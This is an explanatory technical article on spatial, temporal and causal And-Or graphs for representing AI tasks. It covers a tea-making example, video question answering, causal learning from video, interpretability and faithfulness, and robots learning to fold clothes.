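# Spatial, temporal and causal And-Or graphs for representing and inspecting AI tasks

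## What a spatial, temporal and causal And-Or graph is

An And-Or graph is a diagram that shows every permitted way of doing a task or putting an object together in one hierarchy. Some points in the hierarchy require everything beneath them (And), while others require only one of several options (Or). The spatial, temporal and causal And-Or graph (STC-AOG) adds knowledge about the objects a task involves, the order of its actions, and what each action requires and changes. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher then at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his colleagues developed these graphs from the mid-2000s onwards, first for still images, then for surveillance video, and later for planning a robot's actions.

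Much of the interest in the graphs comes from people being able to read them. A robot that plans with one stores its plan as a set of named steps, while a deep neural network stores what it has learned as a very large collection of unnamed numbers. The graph may make the robot easier to check, depending on what the names stand for and whether the robot acts on them.

### One task, four plans

To make tea, someone has to heat water, fetch a cup, put a tea bag in the cup and pour the water over it. All four steps are required, so "make tea" is an And-node, a node that needs all of its children. The water can come from a kettle or a microwave, and the cup from the shelf or the dishwasher, so "heat water" and "fetch a cup" are Or-nodes, each of which needs exactly one of its children. Zhu and Mumford (2006), in *A Stochastic Grammar of Images*, compare an Or-node to a switch. Everything else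 in the graph is a terminal node, a step with no further breakdown.

```
Make tea (And)
 ├─ Heat water (Or)
 │    ├─ boil the kettle              0.7
 │    └─ run the microwave            0.3
 ├─ Fetch a cup (Or)
 │    ├─ take one from the shelf      0.6
 │    └─ take one from the dishwasher 0.4
 ├─ put a tea bag in the cup
 └─ pour the water
```

Whoever builds the graph decides how far to break down the task. "Boil the kettle" could become an And-node, with filling, switching on and waiting below it. *Neural Task Planning with And-Or Graph Representations* (2018) has a similar graph for pouring a cup of water, which splits "get the cup" into moving to the cup, taking it and holding it. The researchers drew that graph's structure by hand, but other groups have had robots learn the structure from human demonstrations.

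The numbers on the branches are probabilities. In this household, people use the kettle seven times out of ten and take a cup from the shelf six times out of ten. Choosing one branch at every Or-node gives a parse graph, which is one concrete plan. The tea graph contains four parse graphs. In the general definition in *Stochastic And-Or Grammars* (Tu, 2015), a parse graph's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its Or-choices.

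| Water | Cup | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| kettle | shelf | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| kettle | dishwasher | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
| microwave | shelf | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| microwave | dishwasher | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |

A third choice, say milk or lemon, would double the number of plans to eight and add only three nodes to the graph. In general, *n* independent two-way Or-nodes under one And-node give 2ⁿ plans from 3*n* + 1 nodes (the And-node, the *n* Or-nodes and their 2*n* terminal nodes). Ten choices give 1,024 plans from 31 nodes, and twenty give 1,048,576 from 61. Nesting choices has the same effect. Zhu and Mumford give the example of a small tree with three branches at every node. It has 10 And-nodes, 30 Or-nodes and 81 terminal nodes, and yields 531,441 configurations, though some may repeat.

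This is why the graph is compact enough to read. It also means that someone who has read and approved all 61 nodes has not looked at a million plans individually, and sensible parts can still combine into a bad plan.

### The graph as a grammar

The word "parse" comes from the study of language. A grammar contains rewriting rules, such as the rule that a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and a stochastic grammar attaches probabilities to the rules. The tea graph is a grammar of this kind in the form of a drawing:

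- make tea → heat water, fetch a cup, put a tea bag in the cup, pour the water
- heat water → boil the kettle (0.7) *or* run the microwave (0.3)
- fetch a cup → take one from the shelf (0.6) *or* take one from the dishwasher (0.4)

Tu explains that an And-Or grammar allows more kinds of smallest units, and more relations between them, than a grammar of English. The units can be words that follow one another in a string, but they can also be image patches that lie side by side or actions that overlap in time. And-Or grammars are just as closely related to planning. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (2016) treats the ordinary context-free grammar as a special case of a library of plans in And-Or form.

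Because the graph is a grammar, a program can use it both to generate plans, working down from the root, and to parse observations, working up from them. For example, if a camera records someone at the microwave and then at the dishwasher, the program looks for the parse graph that best accounts for the recording. Parsing is harder than generating a plan, and Tu proved that finding the most probable parse is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. His own algorithm combines single terminal nodes into progressively larger pieces, and it is fast only when the number of valid pieces of each size stays moderate.

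Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the choices are independent, and often they are not. Suppose the microwave stands next to the dishwasher, so that people who use one tend to use the other. Zhu and Mumford deal with this by adding horizontal links between nodes, which make some combinations more likely and others less. Tu, Meng and colleagues (2013), in *Joint Video and Text Parsing for Understanding Events and Answering Queries*, write the result as an energy:

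E(parse graph) = sum of the energies of its Or-choices + sum of the energies of its relations

P(parse graph) = e^(−E) / Z

Here *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the energy of each Or-choice is the negative logarithm of its probability and there are no relations, the formula gives the product of the probabilities. For kettle and shelf, the energies add up to 0.357 + 0.511 = 0.868, and e^(−0.868) is 0.42. A relation that doubles the weight of microwave with dishwasher, from 0.12 to 0.24, raises the sum of the weights to 1.12. Dividing each weight by this sum gives the four plans probabilities of about 0.375, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.21.

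Zhu and Mumford report an experiment with clocks that shows how much these links matter. A program learned from example clocks how often each alternative occurs (two hands or three, Arabic numerals or Roman) and then generated new clocks from those frequencies alone. These clocks had valid parts in absurd positions. The drawings came to look like clocks only after the program had also learned relations, including relative position, relative size and the hinge that joins the hands. However, relations between arbitrary nodes make parsing much harder.

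### Space, time and cause

The tea graph so far is temporal, since it covers only actions and their order. The full STC-AOG also has a spatial graph and a causal graph, and the meanings of And and Or differ slightly among the three. The wording below follows *A Unified Framework for Human-Robot Knowledge Transfer* (Shukla, Xiong and Zhu, 2015) and Tu, Meng and colleagues.

| Graph | And | Or | Tea |
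|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | parts that make up an object or scene | kinds of the same object | a kettle has a body, a lid and a base; a cup is a mug or a teacup |
| Temporal | steps of an activity | variant ways of acting | heat water, then pour it; boil the kettle or run the microwave |
| Causal | preconditions that are jointly necessary for a change | preconditions that each suffice | the kettle is plugged in *and* someone switches it on; *or* someone runs the microwave |

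In Tu and colleagues' causal example, a door opens either because someone unlocks it and pushes it, or because it is automatic and someone walks up to it. The Or here describes how the world works rather than a choice for an agent. An Or in the temporal graph does mark a choice, so the 0.7 on the kettle is how often the household uses the kettle, not how likely the kettle is to work.

The causal graph relates actions to fluents. A fluent is a property of an object that can change over time, such as whether a door is open or how hungry a person is. In the kitchen, "plugged in" is a fluent of the kettle, and "hot" is a fluent of the water. An action's preconditions are the fluents that must hold before it can succeed, and its effects are the fluents that change because of it.

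If we add a precondition to the tea graph that the kettle must be plugged in to boil, then unplugging it rules out both kettle plans, which have a combined probability of 0.70. The two microwave plans remain, and rescaling their probabilities of 0.18 and 0.12 to sum to 1 gives 0.6 for the shelf and 0.4 for the dishwasher. If the graph also contains the action "plug in the kettle", whose effect is the missing fluent, the kettle plans become possible again with one extra step.

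The three graphs are connected through their nodes. An action at the bottom of the temporal graph links to the objects in the spatial graph that perform it, undergo it or provide its location. The fluents are properties of those objects, and the causal graph connects them to the events that change them. Tu and colleagues were the first to join all three graphs this way, in their work on answering questions about videos.

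### The formal definition

Robotics researchers have since adopted a simpler version. *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2020) defines the graph as six elements, G = ⟨A, F, T, V, R, P⟩.

| Element | Definition | In the tea graph |
|---|---|---|
| A | terminal nodes, each an atomic action | boil the kettle, run the microwave, take a cup from the shelf or from the dishwasher, put the tea bag in, pour |
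| F | object states that matter to the task | kettle plugged in or not, water cold or hot, cup empty or full |
| T: F × A → F | transition rules, which map a state and an action to a new state | plugged in and cold, plus "boil the kettle", gives plugged in and hot |
| V | non-terminal nodes, divided into And-nodes and Or-nodes | And: make tea. Or: heat water, fetch a cup |
| R | production rules | the three rewriting rules above |
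| P | probabilities on the production rules | 0.7 and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4 |

Four of the elements, A, V, R and P, form a stochastic grammar. A program with only those four could produce a plan that uses the kettle even in a kitchen without electricity. F and T make the plan depend on the state of the room.

The video work has a separate causal hierarchy, but this definition has only transition rules on single actions. The meaning of "spatial" also differs. Tu and colleagues use it for the parts and kinds of objects, so that a table is a top above four legs, while Gao and colleagues, whose robot makes salad with a human partner, use it for the physical layout that the task needs, such as where the lettuce and the cutting board are. *Triple Regression for Camera Agnostic Sim2Real Robot Grasping and Manipulation Tasks* (2023) uses the word in the same way as Gao and colleagues, for a robot that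 pours water from a jar into a cup. The definition has no separate letter for locations, which fit most naturally among the object states in F.

### From solving integrals to parsing images

And-Or trees are much older than spatial, temporal and causal And-Or graphs. Early AI programs often tried to solve a hard problem by reducing it to easier ones, which requires both kinds of node. In calculus, for example, the integral of a sum splits into several integrals that must all be solved (an And node), while a single difficult integral may be solvable by any one of several substitutions (an Or node). Slagle's (1961) doctoral thesis at MIT, *A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus*, described SAINT, a program for such problems. By the end of the decade the method was standard enough that Nilsson (1970), in *A Survey of the Literature on Problem-Solving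 Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, made problem reduction one of his three main headings, alongside search through states and formal logic.

In that tradition, a program searches the tree for one set of solvable subproblems that together solve the problem at the root, and it can stop when it finds one. Zhu and Mumford instead used the nodes to represent the whole set of valid configurations, with a probability for each. A category such as "clock" is then the set of all clocks the graph can produce. In a footnote, they warn readers not to confuse their graph with the one that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had used for heuristic search.

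Vision researchers tried grammars in the 1960s and 1970s, then largely dropped them for a quarter of a century. The main obstacle was what Zhu and Mumford call the semantic gap, meaning that no program could reliably turn raw pixels into the symbols the rules operate on. By 2006, researchers had better statistical models and far more data. Annotators at an institute Zhu had founded in China had broken down more than 500,000 images and video frames into labelled parts. Later researchers extended the same graph from objects to events, and then to fluents.

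### Three near relatives

Several other diagrams in robotics look much like an And-Or graph. A decision tree is a series of if-then tests that ends in a single action. In an example from *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017), a robot checks the urgency of its task and its battery level, then either works or recharges. A decision tree has no And-node to group several required steps. A hierarchical task network, which *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning* (2022) draws as a graph of tasks and the methods that break them down, is the closest match. Its tasks correspond to Or-nodes and its methods to And-nodes, but in its classical form the planner selects methods by their preconditions and attaches no probabilities to them. A behaviour tree is a controller that the robot runs, whereas an And-Or graph only records which plans exist. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution*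 (Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione, 2026) describes how a signal travels down the behaviour tree from the root repeatedly, and how the nodes react to each success or failure below them.

### What it means to be able to read a system

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can work out from a system's internals what it does and why. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) distinguishes two ways to achieve it. Engineers can build a model that people can read (intrinsic interpretability), or they can train whichever model performs best and analyse it afterwards (post-hoc interpretability). Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that fields such as criminal justice and healthcare should use only readable models, because explaining opaque models afterwards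 tends to prolong bad practice.

An And-Or graph can produce a system's behaviour or only describe it. One tea-making robot might have a symbolic planner that works directly on the tea graph. Such a planner is a program that chooses actions by operating on named steps and rules. In a second robot, a neural network might turn camera images into arm movements, while a separate program tracks the arm and draws a parse graph of what it seems to be doing. Both robots could display the same diagram, but it produces the behaviour only in the first.

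Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test for language models in which an observer predicts how a model will answer a slightly altered question. If the model's explanation of its original answer is faithful, seeing it should improve the prediction. We can test the kitchen robot's graph in a similar way by unplugging the kettle. According to the graph, a robot that cannot plug the kettle back in should go to the microwave. If it keeps pressing the kettle's switch instead, the graph is a poor account of what drives its behaviour.

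*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard. The explanation must predict the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered interventions of that kind. The second condition would matter for the neural robot because, if its training had not included an unplugged kettle, its odd reaction might reflect the unfamiliar situation more than any fault in the diagram.

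Readability by design is not enough on its own. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) cites the language researchers Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg for the view that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified before it can be trusted". It adds that many "white-box" models are only partly transparent. For a robot with a tea graph, the doubtful part is the grounding, the link between a named node and the sensor readings or motor commands it stands for. A reader can understand "Kettle plugged in", but the detector that decides whether a particular kettle is plugged in at the moment may well be a neural network.

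Even a faithful graph can be wrong about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a scientific model can predict well, and an explanation can match the model exactly, while neither works the way the phenomenon does. Suppose the tea graph contained the rule that water becomes hot because the kettle's light is on. The light and the heating element come on together, so a planner that followed the graph exactly would predict correctly until the bulb failed.

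## Answering questions about video

Tu and colleagues built their joint graph to answer questions about surveillance video. One test question, about a man at a food truck, is "Why does he buy food?", and the correct answer is "He is hungry". Hunger isn't visible in the video, so the answer has to come from a written description of the scene or from the causal graph, which the researchers built by hand. In other work, the same laboratory learned causal links from video instead.

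### Parsing the video and the text

The system takes a short clip and a few sentences of plain English about it. It parses the clip and the text separately, but both parsers use the same hand-made vocabulary of objects, events, fluents and relations.

The video parser first analyzes each frame spatially. It groups line segments and other small visual pieces into candidate objects, then adds and removes candidates until it finds a good interpretation of the whole frame. Next, it processes the frames in order and keeps a list of events that have started but not finished. Buying food, for example, can consist of waiting and then ordering. When the detectors report waiting, the parser marks that part as done and predicts ordering next. Finally, for each detected fluent change, the parser collects the events from a short window just before it and compares them with the alternatives in the causal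 graph. Because detectors make mistakes, the parser keeps several candidate parse graphs.

Tu and colleagues illustrate the text parser with the sentence "Tom is buying food". An off-the-shelf grammar program identifies "Tom" as the subject of "buying" and "food" as its object. A look-up table then maps words to the shared vocabulary, so "buying" and "purchasing" both become the event Buying. Further rules convert the grammatical relations into graph relations, making Tom the Agent of the event and the food its Patient, the thing acted on.

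### Merging the two graphs

The system starts with all nodes from both parse graphs and changes them in three ways. Matching merges nodes that stand for the same thing. If the video parser found a vehicle and the text mentions a food truck, the merged node takes the more specific label, "food truck". Revision removes contradictions, such as a person buying a book from a food truck. Deduction adds facts that follow from the And-Or graph but appear in neither source, for example that someone who has bought food now has it.

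The system looks for the combination of graphs with the highest probability:

P(joint, video graph, text graph | video, text) ∝ P(joint) × P(video graph, text graph | joint) × P(video | video graph) × P(text | text graph)

The factor P(joint) comes from the And-Or graph and favours scenes that make sense. The next factor penalises departures from what the two parsers found, including additions, and the last two measure how well each parse graph fits its input. If several deductions are about equally likely, as when a person's action is too blurred to recognise, the system adds none of them.

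### From a question to the nodes that answer it

The system parses a question in the same way as a description. In "Who has a cap?", the grammar program identifies "who" as the subject of "has" and "cap" as its object. The result is a pattern with blanks, shown here by question marks:

```
?event  is of type    Possess
?event  has Patient   ?cap
?cap    is of type    Cap
?event  has Agent     ?who
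?who    has name      ?name
```

The system writes this pattern in SPARQL, a standard query language for graph databases, and a search program looks for nodes in the joint parse graph that match every line of the query. If the graph contains a Possess event with an Agent link to a person named Tom and a Patient link to a cap, these nodes match and the answer is Tom.

Other questions use other parts of the graph. For a "where" question about buying food, the answer is the location linked to the event, which is the food truck. For a "when" question, the answer is the times attached to the event. The answer to "Why does he buy food?" comes from the Trigger link, which connects a fluent, here the man's hunger, to the event it prompts.

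When there are several joint parse graphs, the system adds the probabilities of those that support each answer. For instance, if the man is buying food in two graphs with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and asking for directions in a third with a probability of 0.3, "buying food" has a total probability of 0.7.

The interface also plays the matching stretch of video and marks the people and objects involved. From this, a user can check who has the cap but not whether the man is hungry.

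### How often the answers were right

The 2013 tests used two small datasets, one from a hallway and one from a courtyard, with fifteen clips each. Five people described every clip at three levels: a sentence or two, a more detailed description, and things that a viewer could only infer, such as "The person is hungry." Tu and colleagues scored the system's answers by F-score, which combines the share that are correct with the share of all correct answers that the system finds. They published the scores only as bar charts. The joint graph scored higher than the video graph and the text graph on "what", "where", "when" and "why" questions. The tests left out "who" questions because each clip contained or singled out just one person.

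The lead was largest on "why" questions. Tu and colleagues explain that the video parser rarely detects causal relations and the descriptions often omit them, so deduction has to supply them from the And-Or graph. The "why" score therefore largely measures how well the researchers' own causal graph agreed with the person who wrote the correct answers. "He is hungry" is a safe guess about someone at a food truck, but it would be wrong about a man buying lunch for a colleague. On the more complex courtyard clips, a moderate amount of deduction recovered more of the scene with almost no loss of accuracy, but beyond a certain point everything it added was false.

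In *A Restricted Visual Turing Test for Deep Scene and Event Understanding*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2015) tested a larger system from the same laboratory on more than 1,000 true-or-false questions about footage from an office, a car park, a garden and an auditorium. An outside company working under the same grant wrote the questions. Across five sets of recordings, the system responded to between 52% and 80% of the questions, and between 59% and 79% of its answers were right. Guessing would get half of a balanced set right. Accuracy fell as questions combined more conditions, because one wrong detection can make the whole answer wrong. The benchmark's open-ended questions covered only "what", "when" and "where", so it did not test "why" answers like those in the food-truck example.

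### Learning causal links from video

Building a causal graph by hand for every new scene is slow. *Learning and Inferring Perceptual Causality from Video* (Fire, 2016) describes a method Fire developed with Zhu for learning the graph instead. It relies on three rules of thumb from research on how people perceive causes. Only people's actions count as causes, a cause comes shortly before its effect, and the strength of a link depends on how regularly the two occur together.

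The program pairs every action on a fixed list with every fluent change and cuts the video into short clips. It begins with a model in which actions and changes are unrelated, then scores each pair by how far the observed frequencies depart from the model's predictions:

score = Σ fᵢ ln(fᵢ / hᵢ)

Here *f* is the observed share of clips and *h* is the predicted share. In an invented example with 100 clips of an office, the light comes on in 20, someone touches the switch in 20, and both happen in 18.

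| Clip contains | Observed (*f*) | Predicted if unrelated (*h*) |
|---|---|---|
| touch, light comes on | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| touch only | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| light comes on, no touch | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| neither | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The pair of a touch and the light coming on scores 0.34. If someone also picks up an object in 20 clips, and the light comes on in 5 of them, that pair scores only 0.002. The program adds the highest-scoring pair to the model and multiplies the probability of each kind of clip by *f*/*h*, so a clip with both a touch and the light coming on becomes 4.5 times as probable. The model then reproduces the observed shares for that pair. The program rescores the remaining pairs and repeats the process until the best score falls below a threshold. In the finished graph, different causes of the same change become the branches of an Or-node.

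Fire tested the method on an office scene with 66 candidate pairs, 10 of them real causes. The four real causes for the door scored between 0.134 and 0.216, and the next pair scored 0.0185. Scores also clearly separated real causes from the other pairs for the light, but not for the computer monitor. Touching the keyboard wakes a monitor only if the power is on, and the program had no detector for the power.

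These results assumed perfect detection of actions and fluents. With 10% of the detections wrong, the program still found the causes, but with 20% wrong it missed them completely. In *Using Causal Induction in Humans to Learn and Infer Causality from Video*, Fire and Zhu (2013) say that the learned links match human perception exactly, but they tested the links against a list of known causes and did not ask volunteers to judge the links.

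### Comparison with human judgements

Fire and Zhu used volunteers to test what the graph could infer about hidden fluents. Fifteen people watched about 20 minutes of video from a hallway and an office. At set times, they divided 100 points among the possible states of things they could not see clearly, such as whether a cup was fuller than before. In the hallway, the graph's estimates were close to the volunteers'. In the office, where the graph had poor action detections and no fluent detections, its estimates were further from theirs, though still closer than an even split of the points. The volunteers also disagreed widely with one another.

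*Inferring Hidden Statuses and Actions in Video by Causal Reasoning* (Fire and Zhu, 2017) extended the graph over time. A light cannot come on twice unless it goes off in between, so if the detectors register two switch-ons in a row, the program either inserts a missed switch-off or rejects a detection. Each video had five to seven of the 21 annotators. An answer counted as a hit if it exactly matched that of the annotator whose answers for the whole video were closest to the system's.

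| Method | Hit rate, actions | Hit rate, fluents |
|---|---|---|
| All answers equally likely | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Detectors alone | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Causal graph over time | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Choosing the closest annotator is generous, but every method had the same advantage. The largest gains came on fluents that the detectors could not pick up. The hit rate rose from 0 to 0.81 for whether water was running, but only from 0.42 to 0.53 for the door, which the detectors could pick up. The graph was therefore most useful for filling in what people would assume. People's assumptions about causes can be wrong, and *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020), in which Zhu's group looked back on this work, concedes that human causal perception is "less rigorous than formal science".

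### Cause or regularity?

Suppose the switch in the invented office is disconnected. A motion sensor turns the light on a second after anyone enters, and by then most people have touched the switch out of habit. Someone enters in 20 of the 100 clips, and the light comes on in exactly those 20. People touch the switch in 18 of them and in 2 others where nobody enters. The table of frequencies is the same as before, so the score is again 0.34. If asked why the light came on, a system using the learned graph would wrongly answer that someone touched the switch.

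Entering the room is a confounder here, because it leads to both the touch and the light. To find the switch's real effect, we have to ask what would happen if we made someone touch it regardless of whether anyone had entered. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as *do*(touch), and Fire gives his formula for it in her review of the field. In this office:

P(light | *do*(touch)) = P(light | touch, entry) × P(entry) + P(light | touch, no entry) × P(no entry) = 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.2

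| | Working switch, no confounder | Disconnected switch, motion sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the link | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Chance of light if we make someone touch the switch | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Chance of light if we stop anyone touching it | 0.025 | 0.20 |

Touching the disconnected switch makes no difference, but no method that uses only these frequencies could tell the two offices apart. If "enter the room" were on the list of actions, it would score 0.50 and the program would choose it first. The program would then probably drop the switch, since in Fire's experiment with a locked door, choosing the real cause lowered the scores of related actions. This protection covers only actions on the list, which could never include a power cut because the method considers only what people do.

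In four cases in Fire's lift experiment, someone pressed the call button and walked away, and the doors opened. A standard measure of causal effect, which compares how often the doors open with and without an action, ranked walking away above pressing the button. Fire's score ranked the button first because it also depends on how often a pattern occurs, and 16 of the 19 door openings followed a detected button press. This helps with rare coincidences but not with common ones, such as touching the disconnected switch.

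The learned links are therefore correlations that the method treats as causes. Fire writes, "We assume that there are no confounders", and the project's code page, *Perceptual Causality Learning*, describes using heuristics "to attribute strong correlations as causal". A correlation can be enough to guess the state of a hidden light, but it fails when someone relies on it to turn the light on. The hand-built link from hunger to buying food records what the researchers believed, and the video experiments never tested it.

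Other work from Zhu's group looked beyond co-occurrence. Shukla and colleagues had their cloth-folding robot infer causes from forces, and *ACRE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) tests whether AI systems can identify the hidden mechanisms behind what they observe. Fire suggested carrying out, on camera, the interventions that would best confirm or refute a learned link. In the office with the motion sensor, someone already in the room could do this by pressing the switch a few times.

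## A robot that learns to fold clothes

The systems in the video experiments only watched, but Shukla and colleagues gave the same kind of graph to a two-armed industrial robot, which watched a person fold clothes and then folded them itself. Other engineers had already built a robot that folded laundry well, so the researchers focused on whether a robot could learn the task from a person and pass it on.

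Cloth is hard to represent with a graph of named states because a shirt can crumple into countless shapes, whereas a door is either open or closed. Garcia-Camacho, Borràs and Alenyà (2022) describe how complex it is to represent, recognise and predict what cloth does when a robot handles it. Folding therefore tests a graph's grounding as much as its structure.

### From a depth image to a fold

The robot's camera records colour and distance across the whole scene. From each frame, the program extracts the cloth's outline, or contour, and a number of keypoints, which on a T-shirt might be the ends of the sleeves and the corners of the hem. The keypoints give a more detailed, less abstract description of the garment than the contour does. The program passes both to a folding algorithm that, according to Shukla and colleagues, works for any article of clothing.

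A simplified version of the three graphs for a T-shirt, with invented probabilities, could look like this:

```
Spatial     T-shirt (And)
             ├─ left sleeve
             ├─ right sleeve
             └─ body

Temporal    Fold the T-shirt (And)
             ├─ Fold the sleeves in (Or)
             │    ├─ left, then right     0.6
             │    └─ right, then left     0.4
             └─ Fold the body in half

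Causal      T-shirt becomes a small rectangle (And)
             ├─ both sleeves are already in
             └─ someone folds the body in half
```

The robot uses the causal graph to plan its next action, carries it out and looks at the cloth again. It learns while it repeats these steps, and nobody has to label the demonstration videos.

### Inferring a cause from one demonstration

Fire's method for learning causes counted how often an action and a change occurred together, which takes many clips. Shukla and colleagues' robot infers a cause from a single demonstration, using a rule from the psychologist Phillip Wolff's Dynamics Model, in which a causal relationship is a pattern of forces.

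The program describes the state of the garment as a list of numbers, which it treats as a point in space. An action pushes the point in some direction with a force *T*, and everything else that acts on the cloth contributes a force *O*. The program adds them to get the net force, *R* = *T* + *O*, and compares it with *E*, the direction of the end state that the camera observed. If *R* and *E* nearly line up, the program records that the action caused the change. The angle between them comes from the usual formula:

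cos θ = (R · E) / (|R| |E|)

In an invented example, two numbers describe a shirt, its width and its length. The shirt becomes narrower, so *E* is (−1, 0).

| What happens | *T* | *O* | *R* | Angle to *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| someone pulls a sleeve inwards | (−5, 1) | (1, −1) | (−4, 0) | 0° |
| someone smooths the collar upwards | (0, 3) | (0, −1) | (0, 2) | 90° |
| someone rests a finger on the shirt while a fan blows the sleeve over | (0, 0.2) | (−4, 0) | (−4, 0.2) | 3° |

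The rule gets the first two cases right. In the third, it identifies the finger as the cause when it was the fan, because it uses only the net force. One remedy would be to remove *T* and recompute the net force. Without the pull on the sleeve, the net force is (1, −1) and the shirt doesn't get narrower, whereas without the finger it is (−4, 0) and the sleeve still folds. Shukla and colleagues don't describe such a check, but they may not have needed one in a laboratory with one person and one shirt.

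A camera can't measure force, so the forces in the rule come from a simulated actuator, a model of whatever is moving the cloth. The inferred cause is only as good as that model. The paper also gives no figure for how closely the two directions must align.

### Learning three graphs and linking them

Shukla and colleagues treat learning as a search for the graph that best explains what the robot has seen and read. With *V* for the video, *L* for the accompanying text and *Gₜ* for a candidate graph at step *t*, Bayes' rule gives:

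best graph = argmax P(Gₜ | V, L) = argmax P(V | Gₜ, L) × P(Gₜ, L) / P(V, L)

"Argmax" means the graph for which the expression is largest. The first factor measures how well a graph predicts the video, and the second measures how plausible the graph is together with the text. The denominator is the same for every graph, so the program can ignore it.

A robot that learns while it watches doesn't have time to score the plausibility of every possible graph from scratch, so the researchers assume that each graph depends only on the one before it, and replace P(Gₜ, L) with P(Gₜ₋₁, L). Taken literally, this factor is the same for every new candidate, so the earlier graph can affect the choice only by limiting which candidates the program considers. Suppose the robot has only seen people fold the left sleeve first, and a new video shows someone starting with the right. If the old graph gives this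 video a probability of 0.01 and a revised graph with an Or-node for the order gives it 0.4, the program adopts the revision.

The program learns the spatial, temporal and causal graphs separately. To learn each one, it marginalises the joint graph, which means it sums over the possibilities in the other two graphs to get a smaller problem. After learning all three, it learns the conditional probabilities that link them, such as which actions go with which parts of a garment. If each graph had 100 candidates, a joint search would have to compare 1,000,000 combinations, while three separate searches would compare 300 candidates before the linking begins.

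The drawback is that a mistake in one graph can remain until the linking stage, even though evidence from another graph might have corrected it earlier. For example, if the program mistakes a crease for the edge of a sleeve, the order of the actions could reveal the error. The causal graph is especially vulnerable to errors in the other two because the force rule takes its states from the spatial graph and its forces from the temporal graph.

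The finished system processed five frames per second. Shukla and colleagues write that this was faster than most robot learning systems that relied heavily on perception, but they give no comparison figures.

### The Knowledge Transfer Test

Shukla and colleagues proposed a test of whether the skill survives being passed on. A person folds a garment, and a human judge scores the result. That person teaches a robot, the robot passes its knowledge to a second robot, and the second robot teaches someone who doesn't know the task. The judge scores each learner, and the first robot passes if all three scores are within 10% of the original. If the demonstrator scored 80, each learner would need a score between 72 and 88.

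| Stage | Who folds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | first person | sets the standard |
| Person teaches robot | first robot | passed |
| Robot passes on its graph | second robot, of a different type | passed |
| Robot teaches person | second person | robot taught the task, but the researchers left closer study for later |

They left the last stage for later because most people already know how to fold clothes, so a volunteer who folds a shirt well after a robot's lesson may have learned nothing from it. They published no scores, so we can't tell how close the robots came to the 10% limit.

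The graph was transferred between robots by saving it from one machine and loading it into another. This is an advantage of storing a task as named steps, because "fold the left sleeve" can be the same step for robots with different arms. But the second robot still needed some way to find the left sleeve and move its own arms. A neural network can also be copied between machines, so this second stage doesn't require a graph that people can read. The last stage, in which a robot teaches a person, comes closer to testing whether people can read the graph, although a robot could also teach someone by folding a shirt in front of them.

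Shukla and colleagues call this a test of faithfulness, meaning that the skill reaches the learner intact. This differs from the faithfulness of an explanation, which is how accurately it describes what produced a robot's behaviour.

### Garments the robot had not seen

In *Robot learning with a spatial, temporal, and causal and-or graph*, Xiong, Shukla and colleagues (2016) added feedback control to the system, so that the robot could adjust its movements as it went, and used one hierarchy both to store knowledge and to plan actions. They report that the robot reproduced the fold accurately after watching a few demonstrations and could also fold other articles of clothing.

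A graph can help with new garments because some of its parts still apply. Trousers have no sleeves, but they can still be folded in half. The robot also needs some idea of what a good fold is, since the steps for a T-shirt won't work for every garment. *Learning Human Utility from Video Demonstrations for Deductive Planning in Robotics* (Shukla, He and colleagues, 2017) separated the goal from the method. The robot learned from people's preferences why a sequence of folds is worth doing, used causal reasoning to work out how to reach each sub-goal, and used a third component to decide which motors to move. It then proposed plans for clothes it had never seen.

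The final shape alone may not be enough to define the goal. *Generalized Inverse Planning* (2020) points out that if folding only meant ending up with a square of the right size, people wouldn't have typical sequences of folds in mind. Its simulated agent learned from 15 good folds by human demonstrators and applied what it learned to unfamiliar clothes. However, the experiment ignored uncertainty in perception, and the researchers gave the agent the ability to predict how an action would change the cloth's geometry. It therefore skipped two of the hardest parts of folding real laundry. Neural systems such as *SSFold* (2024) attempt both on crumpled cloth with a physical robot.

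### Adding spoken instructions

People who teach a task usually talk while they do it. *Jointly Learning Grounded Task Structures from Language Instruction and Visual Demonstration* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2016) uses what they say to decide which groups of actions should have their own node. Six people gave a total of 45 T-shirt-folding demonstrations, describing each step roughly as they did it.

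The program tracks the demonstrator's hands and records the new state of the shirt each time the person grips, moves and releases it. The state is a list of numbers, including the dimensions of the smallest rectangle around the shirt and the largest one that fits inside it. A clustering program then groups similar states. A terminal node is a change from one group to another, for example from a flat shirt to a shirt with its left sleeve folded in. A parser converts the spoken instructions into a standard form that records the action, the part of the shirt and where it should go.

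To build the hierarchy, the program looks for pairs of changes that tend to follow one another and scores each pair:

score = (1 − λ) × P(state) + λ × P(label)

P(state) measures how regularly the two changes go together. It is the average of two ratios: how often the first change leads to the second, and how often the second follows the first. P(label) is the share of occurrences for which the demonstrator described the whole sequence. The weight λ is 0.5 when language is counted and 0 otherwise.

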